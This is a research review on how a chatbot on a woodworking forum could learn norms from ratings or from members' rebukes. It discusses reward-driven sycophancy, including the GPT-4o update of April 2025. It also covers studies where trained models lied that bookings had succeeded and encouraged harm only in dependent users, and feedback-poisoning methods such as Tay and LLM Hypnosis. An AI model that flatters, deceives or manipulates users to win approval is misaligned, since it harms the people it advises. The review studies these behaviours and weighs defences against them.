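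The students gave up nothing by grading, and false enforcement would probably be less common if they had to. False enforcement also seems to require some doubt about the right answer. In a pilot where the simulated tasters praised the wine containing vinegar, the students refused to go along. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, also point to cases where audiences readily suspect enforcers of hiding their own deviance.

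*The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005) simulated how far an unpopular norm could spread from a few fanatics. The norm could take hold when the simulated people saw only their immediate neighbours, but not when everyone was connected to everyone else. A forum with many small, separate sections might therefore be more vulnerable to such norms than one where most members read every thread.

Leibo and colleagues define norms by the pattern of sanctions, so a rule that people enforce without believing in it is still a norm. A bot that learned such a rule would fit in, but it would also help uphold a rule that most members would prefer to drop. An operator could look for these rules by asking members to rate sanctioned posts anonymously. If people who rebuke off-topic jokes in public rate them favourably in private, the bot should probably not adopt the ban.

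### Outrage and dialect

Some distortions come from the platform. Leibo and colleagues cite Brady and Crockett (2023) on how recommendation algorithms promote increasingly outrageous content. If the forum shows the posts with the most reactions first, a furious rebuke may get more readers and more approval than a mild one. Members would then have a reason to write furious rebukes, and a bot would overestimate how much the forum minded the offence. But in the Reddit data of Goyal and colleagues, toxicity slightly reduced a post's chance of a high score, although a post can express outrage without being toxic.

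Other distortions depend on who is being judged. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that both automated systems and human moderators flag posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts. A classifier trained on those decisions would learn to treat the dialect as a sign of offence. It could steer the bot away from ordinary expressions, or misclassify a friendly remark to the bot as a complaint.

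Leibo and colleagues suggest prompting moderators to consider the likely race of the people in a conversation. They also warn that this information is private and that models given it can easily learn to discriminate. They hope that people will sort themselves into communities whose bots don't need it, since a community that tolerates discrimination should struggle to attract new members. But this would do little for someone whose dialect is in the minority on the only good woodworking forum, because they have no comparable forum to move to.

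### Which channel each distortion affects more

There seems to be no study that measures these distortions in both channels at once, so the comparison has to rest largely on inference.

| Distortion | Channel probably affected more | What researchers have measured | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people take part | Direct | How often users rate chatbots | That members rebuke each other more readily, for their own reasons |
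| Injured parties react more strongly than onlookers | Direct | The difference in money games | That the person rating a bot is usually the one it has annoyed |
| Revenge | Observed | Punishment of cooperators in money games | That people seldom feel a need to get even with software |
| False enforcement | Observed | The difference between public and anonymous grading | That most ratings of bots are private |
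| Outrage | Observed | Promotion of outrageous content on social media | That it makes rebukes harsher |
| Dialect bias | Observed | Excess flagging of users' posts | That software also misreads what these users say to a bot |

Politeness is another distortion of the direct channel, as Kongsilp's simulated customers showed when they thanked the bot for failing.

False enforcement and outrage probably depend less on whom a sanction is aimed at than on who can see it. A member who tells the bot off in a busy thread has the same audience to impress as one who tells off the joker, while a member who reports the joker privately to a moderator has almost none. An operator could therefore reduce both distortions in either channel by collecting some sanctions in private, but members would not earn others' trust for those sanctions and so would have one less reason to make them.

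## What each channel teaches beyond the intended norm

Even when every member sanctions sincerely, a bot can learn things that nobody meant to teach. Training makes the bot more likely to repeat whatever earned approval, and in the direct channel that approval often comes from the person it was talking to. Suppose the beginner tells the bot that he will fill the gaps in his dovetail with ordinary wood glue. The glue is weak in a wide gap, so a good reply would tell him to cut the joint again. He may still prefer a reply that says his plan will work, and give it a sincere thumbs-up.

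Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophancy only where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. If the beginner's second joint is better than his first, a bot that tells him so is right, and he would probably press thumbs-up for that too. The click therefore doesn't show whether the bot's agreement was sycophantic.

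### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, the company changed the model's system prompt on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

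In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, it said that the update had combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks probably made the shift worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

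This was an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. According to the first account, the company already regularly used clicks to train its models. The update apparently gave them a larger part in the reward.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because some of them measured much the same thing as the new reward. Before a release, the company gives the model to a small number of users and compares their clicks, their preferences between pairs of replies and how much they use it. The update did well on these measures, but they can't distinguish a model that serves people better from one that pleases them more. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because the users who tried it liked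 it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with the model's behaviour, even when user tests look good.

### How a small preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward makes a model more sycophantic. Let $p$ be the probability that the bot agrees with a user's false belief before training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over its agreeing replies and $m_0$ the average over its correcting replies. The formula for the best policy then gives

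$$p_{\text{new}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement becomes more likely exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Suppose the bot has a 0.2 probability of agreeing with the beginner's plan for the glue, agreeing replies score 0.8, correcting replies score 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Then $m_1$ is about 4.95, $m_0$ is about 2.72, and the probability of agreement rises to 0.31.

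A bot that is nearly certain of the facts has some protection. If it agreed only one time in a thousand, one round of training would raise this to about two in a thousand. But a bot that keeps learning goes through many rounds. With the same rewards, and the latest policy as the reference each time, ten rounds would raise the rate to about 290 in a thousand.

Training can make a chatbot sycophantic even if nobody wants flattery, as long as agreeing replies tend to score higher for whatever reason. Shapira and colleagues tested how often they do by adding a user's mistaken suggestion or objection to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates increased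 sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Someone with a mistaken belief will tend to favour a reply that agrees with it, whereas a separate judge may not hold that belief. They did not test this, but a beginner who rates the bot's answer to his own question is both prompt writer and judge.

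Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. In three collections of human comparisons, they found that people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 20 per cent. But when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, this gap widened from 8 to 23 percentage points. The same gap was 3 points among crowdworkers who had to choose as if they had written the request, and −2 points in a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

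These figures fit the conjecture but hardly test it, because the collections also differ in their prompts, instructions and judges. Across all claims, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the Chatbot Arena voters did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. That seems right, but they did not train any model on the comparisons, and repeated training can amplify a small preference.

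Users could counteract this by pressing thumbs-down whenever a chatbot flattered them, if they noticed. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with a chatbot that was either more or less sycophantic, and they were largely unaware of how the sycophancy affected its answers. One participant blamed a poor result with the more sycophantic chatbot on having asked irrelevant or uninformed questions.

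Real ratings of Claude show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average in conversations where users seemed to have acted against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Thumbs-down therefore seems to work against harms that users have already recognised. Warning users about sycophancy would help only partly. In the formal model of *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), users who suspect sycophancy become convinced of something false much less often than trusting users, but some still do.

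A reward broader than user approval weakens the pull towards replies that could distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions. Sharma and colleagues also used one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose among up to 32 candidates. On prompts designed to invite distorting replies, which users apparently liked, this did not change their share much in either direction.

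### Learning whom to please

Flattery is a fairly mild way to win approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how much further a model might go in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, in repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The four settings were therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice on whether to try something harmful such as smoking, and political questions.

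Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and left out the risks when users were undecided. It also agreed with extreme political views. Users couldn't see when a booking had failed, and the model often told them it had succeeded.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users reward harmful encouragement. These were users whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat everybody else properly. The result held even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

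The other 98 per cent could not prevent this, because the policy sets response probabilities separately for each context. Suppose encouragement earns 1 from a dependent user and −1 from anyone else. A bot that can't tell them apart earns −0.96 on average for encouragement and learns to avoid it. If something in the context identifies dependent users, encouragement earns 1 in those contexts, and the bot learns to give it only there.

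Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety training data into each round. Even when it made up three quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. The harmful models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change.

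The simulated users in this experiment rewarded harm because the researchers designed them to. Later work with real people and newer models supports parts of its findings. The GPT-4o update and the ratings of Claude both suggest that some real users reward replies that are bad for them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that information about the user matters too. They gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of a synthetic user directly before a message that invited sycophancy, and inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. But none of these studies shows a chatbot in public use learning from clicks to single out vulnerable users.

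A forum bot would have plenty of information for such targeting, because it can read years of posts by the members who rate it. It could learn that one regular rewards agreement about Japanese saws and another rewards a good argument. An operator could make this harder by hiding members' names and histories from the bot, but the bot would then find it harder to tell a beginner from a regular who enjoys being teased.

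### When the bot only watches

When two members rebuke another for the kindling joke, the bot has written nothing that could please or annoy them, so it can't earn their approval by flattering them. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses a similar distinction to measure sycophancy. The experimenters first have a model judge an unspecified person's opinion or action. They treat this judgement as the model's independent view because that person will not receive the reply. They then compare it with what the model tells a user who presents the opinion or action as their own.

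But members flatter each other too. If a member tells the beginner that the glue will hold, the beginner will probably thank him. If the software records this as approval, the bot would learn the same lesson as if it had been thanked itself. The two members who rebuked the joker were more impartial than the beginner because the joker was not talking about their joints.

The protection against flattery comes from having a bystander as the judge, and a bystander can also rebuke the bot directly. The observed channel therefore has an advantage only to the extent that more of its sanctions come from bystanders. An operator could get some of the same benefit in the direct channel by recording whether a verdict on the bot's reply came from the person the bot was addressing.

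Bystanders can also be wrong, and a bot that reads their posts may adopt their mistakes. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) measured how strongly language models endorsed false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average endorsement was 0.14 when models saw no peer answers, 0.33 when every peer answer they saw was wrong, and 0.40 when the wrong answers carried a label of authority. Correct peer answers lowered it to 0.09. These shifts happened without any training, so a bot that reads a thread where five respected regulars recommend glue for wide gaps may come to agree with them, even though it gains no reward for doing so.

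### When observed sanctions become a reward

An operator might change the bot's weights by training a reward model on members' sanctions and then training the bot to score well on it. The result of Shapira and colleagues applies to rewards from any source. If a trait is correlated with high scores among the bot's own replies, training will strengthen it.

Observed sanctions can produce sycophancy in this way even if no member likes flattery. Suppose 60 per cent of members' corrections to beginners are harsh, and other members rebuke half of the harsh corrections and none of the gentle ones. A correction then has a 30 per cent chance of drawing a rebuke, while agreeing with a beginner never draws one. A reward model that couldn't reliably separate harshness from correction would give the bot a higher score for agreeing that the glue will hold than for correcting the beginner, even though the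 members only wanted kinder corrections. A good language model can usually recognise tone, so the real effect would be smaller, but repeated training could still amplify it.

Turning the norm into a written rule may not prevent this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for social values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using a judge that applied such criteria. They tested 20 values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasise one of these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained to suppress it. Another 20 values, picked at random, had mixed effects. Still, a forum operator who read the rebukes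 for the kindling joke might write a rule such as "be supportive to beginners".

The observed channel still has one advantage. The members judged each other before the bot wrote its drafts, so the drafts cannot influence those judgments, and the bot can exploit only the errors in the reward model. Williams and colleagues note that hired annotators are generally harder to target than users because the model has no information about them as individuals. A reward model that predicts the reaction of an average onlooker should offer similar protection, but one that accounts for which members are in the thread would not. The protection also weakens if the operator keeps adding new sanctions from threads where the bot posts, because the bot's posts can then influence what members approve of.

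Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy that would suit either channel. When a user holds a false belief, training subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every reply that endorses it:

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big).$$

In the glue example the penalty is 0.3, equal to the advantage that agreeing replies had. The bot would still endorse the plan 20 per cent of the time, as it did before training. Among all policies no more sycophantic than the original, the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. It requires software that can detect agreement and identify false beliefs. That is feasible for glue, but much harder for a dispute between two members about who was rude first.

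### Rules for members and rules for bots

A bot has a role that no member has, so the sanctions it observes may lead it to follow rules that don't apply to it or overlook rules that do.

Some rules make sense only because people have limited time. Suppose forum members get mild rebukes for ignoring newcomers, and a few welcome each new arrival. A bot that applied this rule to itself could greet every newcomer within a second and add three friendly questions to every first post. Each greeting would follow the norm, but together they would make the forum tiresome.

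Other rules apply only to bots. Leibo and colleagues give "don't pretend to be human" as an example of a rule a developer can write into a model's instructions. Members have no reason to rebuke one another for pretending to be human. They can rebuke the bot if they catch it doing so, but nobody will object if the pretence works, so an operator would do better to write down such a rule in advance.

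Researchers know little about how often models make these mistakes. In both NormGym and the debates run by Wynn and colleagues, the newcomer was subject to the same norm as everyone else. A better test would give the newcomer a distinct role, with some rules that apply only to that role and others that exempt it.

### A bot that rebukes members

A thread about the kindling joke contains an example of how to rebuke somebody as well as evidence of a norm. A bot trained to imitate members may learn to write such rebukes, and could end up scolding people too often. Training on direct feedback could instead make a bot too lenient, because members are unlikely to give a thumbs-up to a bot that has just told them off.

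Leibo and colleagues note that chatbots already sanction people by refusing requests, challenging premises or explaining what would be more appropriate. They see some value in this. If a user tells a companion chatbot extremist jokes and it doesn't object, the user may conclude that people tolerate such jokes, and if it replies in kind, the user may think they are normal. But people may not accept that software has any right to correct them. Leibo and colleagues therefore want a proper system of governance to decide what a chatbot may sanction, and they worry about a government requiring chatbots to correct impolite citizens.

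A bot would also enforce a norm more thoroughly than people do. Suppose members of the forum rebuke 60 of every 100 posts that mock beginners and let the rest pass, sometimes because they know the people involved. A bot that rebuked all 100 would make the norm stricter than it had been.

If the bot's own rebukes entered its training data, it could no longer detect a change in the norm. Members might grow more tolerant of mockery and rebuke only 10 mocking posts in 100, but the data would still show a rebuke under every one. The operator should therefore mark the bot's rebukes and exclude them when estimating what members disapprove of. This wouldn't fully solve the problem, because members may not rebuke a post that the bot has already rebuked.

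### The kindling joke in each channel

Suppose one copy of the bot makes the kindling joke, two members tell it off, and it then keeps learning from direct feedback. Another copy sees a long-standing member make the same joke and get the same rebukes, and it keeps learning from what members say to each other. Nobody has run this comparison, so the entries in the table are predictions.

| Later situation | Copy that learns from direct feedback | Copy that learns by watching |
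|---|---|---|
| A beginner posts a crooked drawer | Makes fewer jokes, but may overpraise the drawer to win the beginner's approval | Makes fewer jokes, provided that it thinks the rule covers bots |
| A beginner plans to fill a wide gap with glue | May agree because agreement earns thanks | May agree because it has confused mockery with criticism, or because respected members recommend glue |
| A regular mocks another beginner | Has little evidence about whether to intervene | May copy the members' rebuke |
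| A regular asks the bot to tease him | Can learn from his reaction that he enjoys it | May refuse unless it has seen regulars tease each other |

The best evidence about the glue would come from a knowledgeable member who told the bot directly that its advice was wrong. As a bystander, he would have no plan of his own to defend, and he would be judging something the bot had written.

### Norms that are harmful or pointless

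A bot may also learn exactly the norm that members enforce, and that norm may be bad. Many norms encourage cooperation, but Leibo and colleagues, citing Köster and colleagues (2022), note that some have little material value or even negative value. Sanctions can sustain these norms too, because if members rebuke anyone who breaks a rule, each of them has a reason to follow it, whatever the rule is. This happened with the blue berries in Vinitsky and colleagues' simulations.

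Suppose the forum expects every post to name the species of wood in its first line. This rule may serve no purpose, but following it takes little effort, and a bot that ignored it would only irritate people. A more serious problem would arise if the regulars scoffed at anyone who mentioned the guard on a table saw, because they sincerely believed that guards were for amateurs. A bot that learned from their remarks would leave the guard out of its instructions, and a beginner who followed those instructions could lose a finger.

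Direct feedback from the regulars would teach the bot the same thing. Direct feedback from beginners might help a little, because they can approve of a safety warning without publicly contradicting the regulars. But beginners may not know that the guard matters, and they post and rate less than the regulars do.

The correction would probably have to come from outside the community, most obviously from the company that supplies the base model. Leibo and colleagues think there is no single answer to when a supplier should step in, and give the example of an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. The saw guard is an easier case, and the supplier could require the bot to mention the guard. The regulars would keep pressing thumbs-down on those warnings, and the operator would have to exclude these clicks from the training data, or the bot would gradually learn to drop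 the warning.

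## Coordinated manipulation of feedback and the defences against it

The regulars who press thumbs-down on warnings about saw guards are giving sincere feedback, but other people give false or coordinated feedback to change what a chatbot learns, which is known as feedback poisoning. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, although it is still unclear how much Tay learned from the people who attacked it.

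### What happened to Tay

Microsoft designed the chatbot Tay for people aged 18 to 24. Tay's website said "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay soon began posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours of Tay's release, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group who had exploited a vulnerability. He said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

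Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported at the time that many people believed Tay would repeat a phrase on request and then add it to its vocabulary. Repeating a phrase requires no learning, since a program can do it without storing the phrase. But *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (The Hacker News, 2016) reports that Tay also wrote some of the offensive tweets without being asked to repeat anything. Those tweets might have drawn on what its attackers had sent it, its original training data or the conversation it was in. The attack shows that a group of users can make a public chatbot misbehave within hours, but it is not evidence that false ratings can corrupt a model's weights, because nobody has shown that Tay learned from ratings.

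Leibo and colleagues, drawing on Wolf and colleagues (2017), point out that Tay could not judge its users' credibility. They want a bot to assess whether a user is a trustworthy guide to the norm before learning from them, and suggest that it could do this by privately rating its users. They also think developers should routinely test any learning system against coordinated attack before releasing it.

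### What one user's votes can do

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, July 2025, later revised) provides better evidence about ratings. The attacker in this study is an ordinary user who can write prompts and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but can't write the model's replies or edit its training data. The developer later trains the model on everybody's ratings together, so any change the attacker causes lasts and affects all users. The attacker has to get the model to produce the unwanted content before approving it, but this proved only a small obstacle.

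In most of the tests, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, by KTO on 2,000 rated replies, a tenth of them from the attacker. They then asked it to choose between a good answer and the attacker's. It chose made-up facts about an invented animal 51 to 65 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5 per cent before training. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 81 per cent. For insecure code, it reached only 53 per cent, about the same as random choice, but the model also wrote the insecure pattern in 60 per cent of open-ended coding tasks. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the attack.

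The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the usual amount of feedback, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, the model gave the attacker's answer only 16 per cent of the time. This fits the earlier finding that clicks strengthen an existing behaviour more easily than they create a new one, since the model could presumably already write insecure code but had no prior information about the animal. The loss function also seems to matter. Under DPO, the figures were only 11 per cent for choices and 5 per cent for open-ended answers, although Hillel and colleagues describe the effects as comparable. They did not test any commercial system, and companies may have safeguards that the study could not assess.

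A large number of honest ratings may not protect a model from one attacker. In the financial news test, 100 false ratings were enough for a statistically significant effect, and the success rate was still 73 per cent when the training data included 10,000 ordinary ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker's ratings all push the model the same way, while the ordinary ones mostly concern other things. On the forum, a thousand honest ratings of advice about saws would do little to counter a hundred false ones about glue. An attacker therefore needs a large share of the ratings on one subject, which is easy to get if few other people rate it.

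The KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its earlier behaviour, is not a dependable defence either. *LLM Hypnosis* used training methods with a built-in restraint of this kind, and *Hail to the Thief* (2025) found the penalty insufficient against a related attack on models that train on one another's outputs.

### How few accounts it takes

Collusion is easier when few sincere users rate the bot's answers. Suppose 1,000 sincere users read its advice about glue and 10 of them, or 1 per cent, rate it. Fifteen colluding accounts also read the advice, and all of them rate it. The colluders are about 1.5 per cent of the readers but supply 15 of the 25 ratings, or 60 per cent.

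If the operator recognises the suspicious accounts and counts each of their ratings as 0.2, they contribute 3 of 13, or 23 per cent. They would then need more than 50 accounts for a majority, instead of 11. Persuading 5 per cent of the sincere users to rate would work equally well, because the colluders would then supply 15 of 65 ratings, also 23 per cent. That would not require anyone to decide whom to trust, and people rate much more often when asked.

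### Staged rebukes

Colluders could attack the observed channel by sanctioning each other. Suppose a company that sells glue controls three accounts on the woodworking forum. It uses one to complain that the glue failed, and the other two to reply that people here don't run down good products. To the bot, this looks like the exchange about the kindling joke, with two uninvolved members defending a norm. If the bot learns from the staged exchange, it may stop mentioning the glue's faults.

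No published study seems to have measured how readily a chatbot learns a norm from staged rebukes. Every sanction in NormGym followed a real violation, and Li and colleagues leave noisy feedback to future work. Wynn and colleagues found that a newcomer to a debate copied habits that nobody enforced, which suggests that three colluding accounts might spread a habit just by displaying it, without any rebukes. But that newcomer had only two established members to learn from, and three accounts would stand out less among 200.

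The closest measurement is of false reports. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated groups of competing language-model agents that could report rivals for breaking written norms. Half of the agents in each group were bad. The researchers made some of the bad agents by training models on harmful advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with reporting. These agents still filed many false reports in simulations of social media marketing and of competing chatbot services. Under a rule that removed any agent that was reported, honest agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In a third simulation, where agents shared a fishery, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations, probably because overfishing by others hurt it too.

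These reports removed agents from the simulation and did not teach anybody a norm. Most of the bad agents acted alone, and attempts to recruit others were rare. But the study shows that models will abuse a system of sanctions without being told to, which matters for a forum where some accounts may be software.

Staged sanctions can also mislead people. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) points to experiments showing that signs of popularity influence what people do. A few fake votes might therefore attract sincere ones. In the same study, language-model agents posted and voted in a shared feed. Their wording became more alike, but spreading content over several sources gave it no reliable advantage when the agents saw it equally often. If rebukes work the same way, three accounts that post often could have as much influence on a bot that reads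 the forum as a dozen accounts that post rarely.

The two channels make different demands on an attacker. Apart from the results for ratings, the comparison below is inference.

| | Direct channel | Observed channel |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts needed | One may be enough if nothing limits its ratings | One can rebuke real members, but staging a whole exchange takes at least two |
| What the bot has to do first | Write the unwanted content at least sometimes, so that the attacker can approve it | Nothing |
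| Who could notice | Usually only the operator | Anybody who reads the thread |
| Honest feedback to outweigh | Few ratings, and perhaps none on an obscure subject | Probably more, since members rebuke each other for their own reasons |
| Effect on other members | Little, because most ratings are private | They may start to follow the false norm |

Visibility is the observed channel's main protection, because members can contradict what they see there but can't contradict a private thumbs-up. A member who has used the glue can reply that it does fail, and the bot would then see a dispute instead of the norm the company wanted it to see.

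### Learning whom to trust

Online shops have long faced fake accounts that post invented ratings. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be a fraud and gives suspicious users less weight in training. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) published an early study of this idea for chatbots, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated "helpers", who labelled correctly, and "trolls", who often did not.

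The paper's most successful filter trains a model on part of the labels and uses it to predict the rest. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions too often, the filter discards all of that user's labels. For the remaining users, it removes only the labels that disagree. The table gives the final classifier's error rate.

| Who supplied the labels | No filter | With the filter | All false labels removed |
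|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Half helpers, half trolls who reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Half helpers, half trolls who label subtle abuse as safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

The filter removed most of the damage from ordinary trolls, but it made the damage worse when the trolls wrote only subtly abusive messages and marked them all as safe. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* has the same advantage on a subject that no honest user rates.

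Results from a real chatbot were more modest. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used ratings from the public release of Meta's BlenderBot 3, in which about 30 per cent of users sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the bot. Filtering by user raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on the ratings only from 80.7 to 82.0 per cent. A reward model trained on paid annotators' judgements reached 88.8 per cent with about a quarter as many labels. The comparison favours the annotators because the test also used annotators' judgements as the correct answers. Annotators would also be less help with a forum's local norms.

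Filtering may have helped so little because rude users often rated replies honestly. In hostile conversations, annotators approved of 77 per cent of the replies that users had not rated, but only 36 per cent of those that users had marked as off topic. If an operator ignored everyone who swore at the bot, it would lose many accurate complaints.

An operator can also build up trust from each account's record. In one of Ye and Steinhardt's systems, an agent with $v$ confirmed reports and $f$ rejected ones has the reputation

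$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+f}.$$

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. An agent with 10 confirmed reports and 5 false ones also has $12/18 = 2/3$, so it can offset its lies with honest reports. To prevent this, a second version counts each false report more heavily than the last, replacing $f$ with $k(1+2+\dots+f)$. With $k=3$, the same agent's reputation falls to $12/58$, or about 0.21. This version was the best or second best of five systems in 11 of 12 settings. A harsher system, which removed any agent whose report was rejected, sometimes did better but did worse than chance in one setting, partly because it punished honest mistakes as severely as lies.

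A forum bot would have difficulty confirming a report. Ye and Steinhardt used a language model to compare the reported behaviour with written norms, but the bot is trying to learn what the norms are. It could verify that somebody criticised the glue, but not that the forum objects to such criticism. A fixed judge, such as the frozen reader in Kongsilp's experiments, has the same limitation, because it can detect whether a member expressed disapproval but not whether the member meant it.

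### When filtering silences a minority

An operator without written norms may judge users by how well they agree with everyone else. Suppose 100 members rate the bot, and 10 of them are friends who like it to greet their work with affectionate insults. The other 90 disapprove, and a filter gives each of the 10 a weight of 0.2 because their ratings look like a troll's. Their share of the total falls from 10 per cent to 2 in 92, or about 2 per cent. One method that Ju and colleagues tested reverses suspicious labels instead of dropping them, so it would record the friends' approval as disapproval.

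The experiments show signs of this problem. Against the ordinary trolls, only 54 per cent of the examples that the best filter removed were troll examples; the rest were honest. The filter still improved the average result, so an operator who looked only at overall accuracy would see no reason to worry. *Hail to the Thief* makes a similar objection to a filter that discards replies with unusual rewards, because such replies are not necessarily malicious, and early in training a few unusual successes may be what the model most needs to learn from.

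Repeated training could make this worse. A bot that has not learned from the friends' ratings will predict them less accurately next time, and the filter will then treat the friends as even less reliable. Ju and colleagues did not test whether errors build up in this way.

Judging raters by agreement also fails when colluders outnumber honest raters. In Ju and colleagues' study, trolls made up half of the users and reversed 80 per cent of their labels, so about 60 per cent of all labels were still correct. But in the glue example, the colluders supply 60 per cent of the ratings. A filter based on majority agreement would give the weight of 0.2 to the ten sincere users, which would raise the colluders' share from 60 per cent to 15 in 17, or 88 per cent.

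### Limits on accounts and agreement between groups

An operator can avoid judging users by treating all accounts alike and limiting each one's influence. If every account had one vote per subject, the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* would have needed 100 accounts to vote 100 times on the same piece of news. Hillel and colleagues did not test this or any other defence. A limit would not stop the fifteen colluders, who each rate the advice only once, and it would reduce the influence of a knowledgeable member who corrects the bot every day. It also works only if creating accounts is difficult.

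Another option is to accept a norm only if groups that usually disagree both support it. Community Notes, the system on X that adds context to misleading posts, uses a similar rule. Suppose the ten sincere raters of the glue advice form two groups of five with different tastes. If all fifteen colluders have rating histories that match one group, they can outvote that group but not the other, and their campaign fails. If they learn how the operator divides the raters, they can split up and outvote both groups, though they would first have to build convincing rating histories for each.

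Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on a chatbot's feedback. Its main drawback is that a norm held by only one group can never pass. The friends who enjoy insults would again fail to get their norm adopted, because the rest of the forum would have to approve of the insults too. An operator could reduce the problem by requiring broad agreement only for norms that apply to everyone, and letting the bot learn separately how to treat people who have asked for something different.

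### Keeping what the bot learns local

Leibo and colleagues propose that what a bot learns from one person or setting should not affect its behaviour in another unless the two have something in common. If each forum trains its own copy, the glue company can corrupt only the copy on the forum it has joined. Keeping saved notes separate limits the damage in the same way. *SMSR* (2026) warns that when many users share one memory store, one person's interactions can affect the replies to all later users. It cites an earlier attack that inserted false entries in about 98 per cent of attempts.

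*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with simulated users in which dividing up the memory store, or checking who owned each entry, stopped one user's data from reaching another. The experiments were about leaks of private information, but the same separation also prevents a false note from misleading other users if the software never retrieves it for them. On a forum, though, members are supposed to share what the bot learns. A barrier between individuals would block norms as well as false notes, so the barrier has to run between communities.

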